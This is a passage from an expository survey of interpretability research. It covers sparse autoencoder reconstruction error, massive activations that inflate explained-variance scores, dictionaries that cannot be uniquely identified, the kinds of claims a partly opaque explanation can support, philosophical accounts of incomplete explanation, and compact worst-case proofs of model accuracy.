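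Engels and colleagues then extended the two trends to much larger dictionaries. The total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain as well. They call the part that would disappear absent features. The following percentages of the activation's variance are invented, but they follow the pattern:

| Dictionary | Unexplained | Absent features | Lasting linear error | Nonlinear error |
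|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Larger | 25 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |

In this example, the linear map predicts half of the small dictionary's remainder (15 of 30) and 40% of the larger one's (10 of 25). Adding features to the small dictionary might absorb a third of its remainder. In practice, the division has to be extrapolated, because nobody has trained the unlimited dictionary.

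A linear map predicted the remainder's squared length even better than its direction, explaining 70–95% of the variance in most tests and less in the first and last few layers. The errors of small SAEs also predict those of large ones, token by token, so a large SAE will probably reconstruct badly the same passages that a small one does. This finding is more useful because anyone who has the SAE can compute the remainder's length directly.

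The remainder's predictable length is also a clue to what it contains. Suppose the remainder is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength s. Each present feature adds s² to the squared length, and a linear map can reproduce this by multiplying the feature's strength by s. Unstructured noise has no such relationship to the activation. The length of the nonlinear error was noticeably harder to predict than that of the linear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

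### What the two parts contain

Error can be linearly predictable even when no feature is missing. If the reconstruction of an activation a were 0.9a, the error would be 0.1a, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% too short, but the cosine similarity between the predicted error and the activation was only about 0.5. Roughly a quarter of the predicted error's squared length therefore lay along the activation, and shrinkage can't explain the rest. Noise confined to certain directions would also be linearly predictable, and it would remain at any dictionary size.

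Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of mistakes the SAE introduces. To test whether it differs from the linear error, they trained a new SAE on each, using errors from a dictionary whose remainder was split about equally between the two. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error. Automatic descriptions of the features were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear error. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are too small to show that the linear error consists of features and the nonlinear error doesn't.

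Engels and colleagues got clearer results with artificial data. They used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations, so they knew which features the data contained, and then added noise either to these activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 for the noise in the activations and 0.90 for the error introduced by the SAE. However, the method failed on artificial activations built from random directions, so its success on real activations depends on how closely they resemble an SAE's output.

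Another experiment is evidence against the idea that a poor encoder causes most of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for better feature strengths. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. The nonlinear error fell when more features were active at once, so part of it may come from the limit on active features. Raising that limit is a more promising remedy than enlarging the dictionary, but it makes each explanation longer.

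Researchers can also trace some of the remainder to earlier computations. Features from the preceding attention block, MLP and residual stream predicted 6–10% of the total error at one layer of Gemma 2 9B. In a circuit graph, researchers could use this to connect a small part of an error node to readable features instead of treating the whole node as a starting point.

### How much behaviour the remainder carries

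The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added only one part of the remainder back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost predictive accuracy roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear error helped perhaps slightly more than its size suggested. A larger dictionary would therefore recover some of the lost behaviour, but the remainder it left would still affect predictions.

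The size of the total loss depends heavily on how one expresses it. A common score compares the reconstruction with setting the activation to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million features, scored 98.2% on GPT-4. Yet replacing the activation at just one layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised GPT-4's prediction loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power used for GPT-4.

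Both figures describe the same SAE. Zeroing the residual stream removes nearly everything the model has computed, so even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Suppose the original loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 16%. Language models need much more training to reduce their loss by that much. The compute comparison is more informative, but it describes average predictions, so the altered GPT-4 may not make the same mistakes as the smaller model.

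*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still cites the 10% figure and describes reconstruction errors as poorly understood. However, some newer SAEs appear to have no loss to recover. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that a language model predicts the next token better with the SAE's reconstructions than with its own activations. The method uses the next token to select layers, which could leak the answer into the reconstruction. The paper rejects this explanation and reports that the same selection rule did not reproduce the effect with SAEs trained separately for each layer. It also presents the effect as new to SAE research, but *Prisma* (2025) had already described it in some layers of the image models CLIP and DINO, and suggested that the reconstruction may remove noise.

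A reconstructed model with a lower loss than the original is still unfaithful, because its predictions differ from those of the model the explanation is supposed to describe. Even an unchanged loss wouldn't prove that the two models agree, and completeness scores based on correct labels have the same limitation. Measuring the KL divergence between the two models' predictions avoids both problems.

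### Reconstruction error and random error

In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in the small language model GPT-2 with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the originals. In every layer, the reconstructions changed the next-token probabilities about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, and shrinkage was not the cause.

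Random error is a weak comparison, though. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so a random error of length 1 typically moves the activation by only about 0.04 along any given direction. An SAE error of the same length can do far more damage if it lies along a direction the model is sensitive to, as in the two-dimensional example.

Later results support this explanation. Engels and colleagues report that the gap disappeared when Heimersheim and Mendel, and later Lee and Heimersheim, replaced the random directions with the difference between two randomly chosen activations. An SAE error therefore does about as much damage as an equally large step in a direction in which real activations differ. This makes "pathological" too strong a word, but anyone who treats the remainder as random noise would still underestimate its effect.

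Circuit analysis provides some evidence of how the errors affect performance. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary report, revisits the subject-verb agreement task of Marks and colleagues, using Gemma 2 2B. Removing the residual-stream errors again ruined the circuit's performance, but restoring a narrow group of readable features in later layers fully recovered it.

The damage must therefore have passed mainly through those features. The researchers suggest that the errors contain early versions of the features, spread over several layers, which an SAE trained on one layer can't detect. But removing the errors may have produced activations so unusual that they disrupted the later features, even if the errors carried no information about the sentence. Restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear error would help distinguish these explanations.

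Averaging also hid many failures in this experiment. A circuit with about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833, but this fell to 0.526 on sentences where the full model was confident. The circuit worked well for about half of these sentences and failed almost completely for the others.

### When one direction dominates the variance

Explained variance can also be high because the activations contain one very large component that is easy to reconstruct. Language models often produce massive activations, which are huge values in a few coordinates that attract attention to particular tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in ten language models and found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

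The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained. PC1 accounted for about 99.89% of the total, which leaves 0.11% for all other directions. A third of that is about 0.04% of the total, so leaving it unexplained barely lowers the score. Those other directions may contain most of the information a user wants to read, such as the topic of a text or the number of a noun.

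How much this matters depends on the dictionary. For Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, the unexplained share outside PC1 was typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the reported share. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so this problem probably doesn't explain their findings. The typical ratio was 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope. But Qwen Scope's developers had removed extreme activations during training, and when Delisle and Tan did roughly the same in their evaluation, the ratio fell to about 1.03. To interpret a reported score, a user needs to know which tokens it includes and whether the developers rescaled the activations first.

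Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, is a form of residual completion. They remove the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the rest and add the exact component back to the reconstruction. With the same limit on active features, the increase in the model's prediction loss was up to 44% smaller with the new SAEs than with ordinary ones. The new SAEs also reduced the error outside PC1, by 33.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models, so most of that error remained.

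### Zero error with different features

Even an empty remainder would not show that an SAE had found the right features. Delisle and Tan prove this for activations that all lie along one line. In that case, an SAE that limits only the number of active features can reconstruct every activation exactly with any of infinitely many dictionaries.

In the simplest construction, v is the direction of the line, u is any direction at right angles to it, and both have length 1. For an angle θ between 0° and 90°, the dictionary contains two features:

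d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

To rebuild an activation a·v, where a is positive, the SAE gives each of the two features the strength a / (2 cos θ). The parts along u cancel, and the parts along v add up to a. Every choice of θ gives a different dictionary that reconstructs the activation perfectly. Adding the opposites of the two features to the dictionary covers negative values of a.

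Take the activation (6, 0), and let cos θ be 0.6 and sin θ be 0.8. The features are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 5:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.6, −0.8) = (6, 0)

A dictionary with the single feature (1, 0) and a strength of 6 works equally well. If there is a third coordinate, the pair (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) does too. As θ approaches 90°, the features that use the second coordinate become almost perpendicular to those that use the third, so two dictionaries can both have zero error even though their features are almost entirely different.

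As with the exact factorisations of image activations, perfect fidelity doesn't settle which features matter. Suppose the head has the weights (1, −4) from the two-dimensional example, so its output for (6, 0) is 6. Here is what happens when somebody deletes features:

| Features deleted | Remaining activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0) | 6 |
| The single feature (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
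| Only (0.6, 0.8) | (3, −4) | 19 |
| Only (0.6, −0.8) | (3, 4) | −13 |
| Both members of the pair | (0, 0) | 0 |

Deleting one member of the pair has a much larger effect than deleting the single feature. Most of this effect comes from the second coordinate, which was zero in the original activation, so the deletion test measures the damage from breaking a cancellation that the dictionary created.

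The proof covers only activations on a line, but real SAEs behave similarly along PC1. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 on the same data with different random starting values, then ranked the features by how much deleting each one increased the model's loss. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In GPT-2 and three other models, deleting only the part of each important feature perpendicular to PC1 produced 88–100% of the average increase in loss from deleting the whole feature, as expected from the cancellation in the example.

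Gao and colleagues mention a more extreme case that isn't limited to a line. A dictionary with infinitely many features could have one for every possible activation. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with a single active feature, but the features would reveal no structure. Low error and few active features together are therefore not enough to make a dictionary useful.

An additional requirement can narrow the choice. In the example, the pair has a total strength of 10 and the single feature has a strength of 6, so a penalty on total strength favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important features with a match in another SAE rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. The reconstruction error changed by less than 1%, so no one could have detected the difference from that error alone.

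Agreement between SAEs doesn't prove the features are right either. With the penalty, 73% of the most important features were still only partly aligned with PC1. Bypass also made the top features much more consistent, but only 44–68% of all features had a match in another SAE. Before relying on a feature, a user can train a second SAE and check whether it reappears. If it doesn't, the explanation may depend on the random starting values, however small the remainder is.

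## Whether a partly opaque account counts as an explanation

Whether an account with an unreadable remainder still explains anything depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Take a classifier of skin lesions that has a few named concepts and a remainder. People could use its explanation to support four different claims:

| Claim | Example | What it requires of the remainder |
|---|---|---|
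| Contribution | "The veil raised the score for malignant." | Nothing about its size |
| Sufficiency | "The veil and the streaks are enough for this answer." | An effect smaller than the decision margin |
| Absence | "The model does not use skin colour." | A search of its contents, or a bound on its effect |
| Mechanism | "This is how the model recognises melanoma." | No important step of the computation in it |

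### What the remainder does to each claim

To test a contribution claim, one removes the concept from the activation, leaves the remainder unchanged and runs the head again. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, this lowers the output from −1 to −4, so the claim that the concept contributed +3 is true, even though the remainder determines the answer.

With a nonlinear head, the concept's contribution depends on the remainder. If the head multiplies the two coordinates, removing a concept part of (3, 0) lowers the output by 3 when the remainder is (0, 1) and by 6 when it is (0, 2). The result then applies to one input and is weak evidence about others. The test also measures only the concept's own path. If the remainder holds a second copy of the concept, as it can in a hybrid bottleneck, the test does not measure that copy's effect.

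Whether the concepts suffice for an answer depends on the remainder's effect. Suppose the model answers "yes" when its output is positive. The full output is m + e, where m comes from the concepts alone and e from the remainder. The answer is the same without the remainder if e is smaller than m in size, or if both have the same sign. In the two-dimensional example, m is 3 and e is −4, so the concept does not suffice. If the second coordinate were 0.5 instead of 1, e would be −2 and the concept would suffice. The sidechannel independence score measures how often a test of this kind succeeds.

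People may also mean the stronger claim that every input with these concept scores gets this answer. That claim requires a limit on the remainders that can occur with those scores. If the second coordinate always lies between −0.5 and 0.7, the remainder lowers the output by at most 2.8 and the claim holds.

Claims that a model does not use a property are the most fragile, because a single hidden use makes them false. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses a dispute about COMPAS, a proprietary model that the US justice system uses to predict whether people will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which correlate with race.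 An explanation can therefore contain a property that the model does not use. Conversely, a model whose named concepts leave out race can still use it through the remainder.

One way to support an absence claim is to search the remainder, for example by training a classifier to predict race from it. If the classifier fails, a better one might still succeed. Success would show that the remainder contains the information, but the model may ignore it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list inferring that a model uses information because a probe can read it among the field's common mistakes.

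The other way is to bound the remainder's effect. If it never moves the final score by more than 0.2 in either direction, the final scores of two defendants with the same concept scores can differ by at most 0.4, whatever the remainder contains. This shows that any use of race through the remainder is small, but not that the model ignores race. The concept scores need checking too, because they can leak information about race.

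A claim about a mechanism has to specify the steps and how each leads to the next, so it is incomplete if the remainder carries one of the steps. An empty remainder doesn't establish the mechanism either, because different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations exactly. Joshi and colleagues add that interventions usually reveal one route to a behaviour. If replacing the activations of some components changes the model's answers, those components can influence the answers. This doesn't justify calling them "the" mechanism, because other components may be able to do the same.

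Joshi and colleagues sort evidence by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. For a model that refuses harmful requests, the lowest rung covers whether an activation predicts refusal. The middle rung covers whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The highest covers whether the model would have refused one particular request if the activation had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could interpret roughly half as claiming more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it doesn't mean that half the findings are wrong.

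They also call claims on the highest rung largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for contribution claims. Anyone with access to a network can run the same input twice and change one activation the second time, whereas nobody can give the same patient two treatments at the same moment. It is much harder to show that the change altered only the concept.

### The demand that nothing stay opaque

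Rudin would reject most partly opaque explanations for high-stakes decisions. In Rudin's argument, an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates a black box, meaning a model people can't understand directly. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, so any explanation of one must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

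With residual completion, the completed model agrees with the original on every input because it contains the original. The readable part is still an imperfect imitation, so Rudin's argument applies to that part.

For concept-based models, the strict position requires predictions to rest only on units people can interpret, which Debot and Marra call representation interpretability. Kumar and Ahuja object to unreadable residuals on the same basis. Rudin's standard is slightly looser. It allows a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output must rise with a certain variable. If a hybrid bottleneck has a positive weight on "blue-whitish veil", its output rises with that concept as long as the residual stays fixed, so it might fall near the loose end of the spectrum.

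The most serious objection to the strict rule is that it lowers accuracy, as the comparison of plain and hybrid bottlenecks on CIFAR-100 showed. Rudin replies that people often assume this trade-off without checking. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

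This reply is convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something. It is weaker for images and text, where researchers first have to find the concepts. Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but that experience comes mainly from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance.

The step from 10% errors to no trust at all is also questionable, because it assumes that the user can't tell which explanations are wrong. If the remainder can be computed, the user can run the head with and without it on each input and flag the cases where the outputs differ. This check can't detect an explanation that gives the right output for the wrong reasons. An explanation that cites race could pass it for every defendant even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history.

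Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers have to verify the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", as they would any other claim. Their example is attention weights, which many people took as a direct view of a language model's reasoning until later studies cast doubt on that. Bottlenecks with random concept vectors show even more clearly that forbidding a remainder doesn't by itself produce an explanation, since they have no side channel and their concepts mean nothing.

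### Faithfulness by degree

Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. They complain that researchers keep publishing counterexamples that each show only that a method is unfaithful in some case. They want a way to measure whether an explanation is faithful enough to use, but they leave defining that measure to future work.

A single score may not show where an explanation fails. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants, and 100 are under 25. One explanation disagrees with the bank's model on 100 applicants scattered across all ages. Another disagrees only on the 100 applicants under 25. Both agree with the model on 90% of applicants, but the second is useless to a 22-year-old. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space, which would reveal the problem if someone thought to divide the applicants by age. Computing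 the remainder's effect for each applicant would reveal it without anyone having to choose the right grouping first.

Deciding what an explanation's grade should measure is harder. If the remainder supplies 5% of every applicant's score, a statement about what income contributed can be exactly right while "the model does not use postcodes" is false. A single grade for the whole explanation can't show both, so it makes more sense to grade each claim using the conditions above.

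Jacovi and Goldberg argue that whether an explanation helps people make better decisions is not a test of its faithfulness. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the explanations that look sensible, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

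A related view has become prominent in work on language models. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on practical tasks that stand in for the final goal. Joshi and colleagues object that success on such a task carries over to the final goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real one. They cite classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, which failed when the data changed.

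Their alternative is to state the assumptions under which the evidence supports only one answer. To separate sentiment from topic, for instance, the data must include texts in which one changes without the other. Researchers then know what to check, but the assumption may fail on unfamiliar inputs, so practical tests are still necessary.

### Marked gaps and hidden gaps

Philosophers of science have long debated how much an explanation may leave out. Carl Hempel held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular conditions. In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), he observed that historians rarely do this. They usually offer an explanation sketch, which indicates the relevant laws and conditions only vaguely and must be filled out. An acceptable sketch points to where the missing statements might be found, so that research can support or refute the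 sketch.

By this standard, a marked gap is better than a hidden one. Researchers can use an error node to identify which layer and word to investigate, which they can't do with a list of concepts printed beside the completed model's accuracy. But marking the gap doesn't complete the explanation. If the sketch leaves out a condition that changes the outcome, the outcome doesn't follow from what remains. For example, a concept that contributes +3 toward "yes" can't explain the answer "no".

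Peter Railton set a more permissive standard in *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981). He imagined an ideal explanatory text containing everything relevant to why an event happened. Nobody writes such a text in full, but a statement is explanatory to the extent that it gives information about that text. On this view, an explanation may omit something that changes the outcome, as long as it is true. "The concept contributed +3" counts, and so does "the remainder contributed −4", which gives the size and direction of the missing part. "These concepts are the model's reasons" doesn't count, because it implies that nothing is missing.

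Neural networks are an unusual case for Railton's account because researchers can record every operation behind a prediction, so they already have much of the ideal text. They lack a readable description of all of it, and a remainder is the part that their description leaves out.

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a certain change. A good description of a mechanism shows how each stage produces the next, while a mechanism sketch has gaps or black boxes in that sequence. Craver later warned about filler terms, such as "encode" and "process", that stand in for an activity nobody has described. These terms are harmless as placeholders, but a reader may mistake them for the missing description. "Encodes" is also one of the verbs that Joshi and colleagues picked out.

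Circuit graphs contain both kinds of gap. Their error nodes are visible black boxes, but they also omit the computation of the attention patterns without marking the omission. By the mechanistic standard, either gap is a defect if the missing stage affects the outcome, though readers can see only the first gap in the graph.

### Leaving out something that changes the outcome

Scientists also leave things out on purpose. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this practice to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. The objection is that explanation models compute a different function from the black box and sometimes make different predictions, so they probably provide little understanding. Fleisher accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as though they never interact, yet students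 who learn it understand gases better.

Fleisher's main example is LIME, which makes many slight changes to one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. He argues that the linear model is an idealised model of the black box. Like the gas law, it can be useful even though it misdescribes how its target works.

Some of Fleisher's idealisations leave out things that make almost no difference, as the gas law does at low pressure. Fleisher also allows an idealisation to omit something that changes the outcome, provided its purpose is to show one causal pattern. For example, vampire bats that have fed will share blood with hungry ones. To explain how this habit could spread, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction matter in reality, but including them would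 obscure the effect of reciprocal sharing.

That is a good defence of contribution claims, but it doesn't extend easily to individual decisions. The bat model explains how sharing could spread in general, whereas a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused this application. Fleisher himself says that if the bank gives low income as its reason, low income must be what drove the decision. If the remainder reversed the decision, an explanation that omits it doesn't meet that condition.

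Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, applies a stricter theory, in which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference. The gas law passes because physicists can check it against more accurate equations, whose added terms for the interactions between molecules become vanishingly small at low pressure. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution fails because it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travels much further, and so attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

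Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that methods such as LIME aim at idealisation, not that they achieve it. To check this, Sullivan suggests a test based on the work of the philosopher Michael Strevens. Let X be all the features of an input, b the black box's decision and I the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

b(X − Y) = b(X) for every subset Y of I.

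Sullivan knew of no one who had run this test, but thought LIME and a similar method, SHAP, would be at risk of failing it, because other researchers had manipulated both to hide the feature that mattered most.

The same test applies to a remainder, and here it matters that the test covers "every subset". Suppose the concepts contribute +3 and the remainder has two parts, which contribute +4 and −4. Both parts matter, but they cancel on this input, so switching off the whole remainder leaves the output at 3 and the remainder appears irrelevant. Removing only the +4 part changes the output to −1, which reverses the answer.

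With 20 parts there are more than a million subsets, but a linear head means we don't have to try them all. The worst deletion removes every part that supports the answer and keeps every part that opposes it. The test succeeds if the opposing parts add up to less than the concepts' contribution. Here the opposing parts total 4 and the concepts contribute 3, so the test fails.

Sullivan also asks whether the audience knows where the distortions are. Physicists know when to stop trusting the gas law, but an idealisation that satisfies scientists can still mislead patients and loan applicants, who lack that background. On this view, a successful explanation includes marking the remainder. For a similar reason, Rudin suggests calling an approximation a "summary of predictions" instead of an explanation, so that people are less likely to mistake it for the model's reasoning.

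Even a complete explanation of a model does not by itself show how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy compares a model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Neither comparison shows that the model reaches its answers in the way the phenomenon produces its outcomes. A perfect explanation of the lesion classifier, with no remainder, might reveal that it relies on irregular streaks, but biologists would still have to find out whether streaks play any part in how melanoma develops. Oh and Jin allow that such an explanation can suggest a hypothesis if independent theory or evidence supports it.

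### Assuming the worst about the remainder

A linear head makes the worst deletion easy to find. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried something similar for very small whole networks, turning explanations into proofs that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They assume that the unexplained parts of the network take the values that would harm it most, which they call pessimal ablation, whereas researchers usually test an explanation by setting those parts to zero or to their average. The network's actual accuracy is guaranteed to be at least as high as the accuracy that remains under this assumption.

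Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. According to the explanation, the attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. A separate direct path, which carries the last number straight to the output, hardly matters.

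The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs, which gives the exact accuracy without an explanation of how the network works. Shorter proofs use the explanation to treat parts of the network separately, but then have to assume that the parts' worst cases occur together.

Suppose the network is right whenever the sum of two scores is positive, and both scores depend on the same number y. When y is 0 the scores are 1 and 0, and when y is 1 they are 10 and −9. The sum is always 1, so the network is always right. A proof that takes the lowest value of each score separately gets 1 − 9 = −8, which is negative, so it can't show that the network is right.

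Knowing how the parts vary can repair this. Suppose the second score also varies by up to 0.1 with some other quantity. For each y, one can move the second score's average over to the first score, which gives 1 in both cases, and take the worst case only of the variation that is left. The bound is then 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Gross and colleagues used this regrouping in many of their proofs. These are some of their results, averaged over the 151 networks:

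| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the network's paths, then check each exhaustively | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to reduce the cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without regrouping | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Also approximate the direct path | 63.3% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the approximation's error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

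The last proof guarantees a correct answer for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the networks get nearly all of them right and the direct path contributes almost nothing to their performance. In an average-case test, Gross and colleagues set to zero another minor part, which makes attention depend on a number's position, and accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. This is good evidence that the part is unimportant on typical inputs, but it doesn't bound the harm the part could do in combination with other unexplained parts.

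Errors can also compound. The rule for where to look comes from multiplying several matrices, and the product's largest component is about 620 times the size of the next, so keeping only that component causes little error. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Even in simple addition, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs must allow for 100.

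*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation in terms of causal mechanisms. Gross and colleagues' results give this some support, since proofs of the same kind and length gave tighter guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation's approximation more closely. But a loose guarantee doesn't show that the explanation is wrong. Regrouping raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without changing the networks, so the result also reflects the skill of whoever writes the proof. The proof's length matters too, because running the network on every input gives the best guarantee but explains nothing, much as a completed model with no concepts has perfect fidelity but explains nothing.

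A worst-case bound is the right evidence for the stronger kind of sufficiency claim and for absence claims. If a remainder changes one answer in a thousand, a model without it still agrees with the original 99.9% of the time, yet all the changed answers could involve the property that the model supposedly ignores. Useful bounds are hard to get for realistic networks. Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one layer and no multilayer perceptrons, and even there some of the bounds were useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

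They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. Such estimates would probably be much closer to the networks' real accuracy, but less useful for supporting claims that something is absent, because the inputs that worry people may be the unusual ones on which the errors add together.
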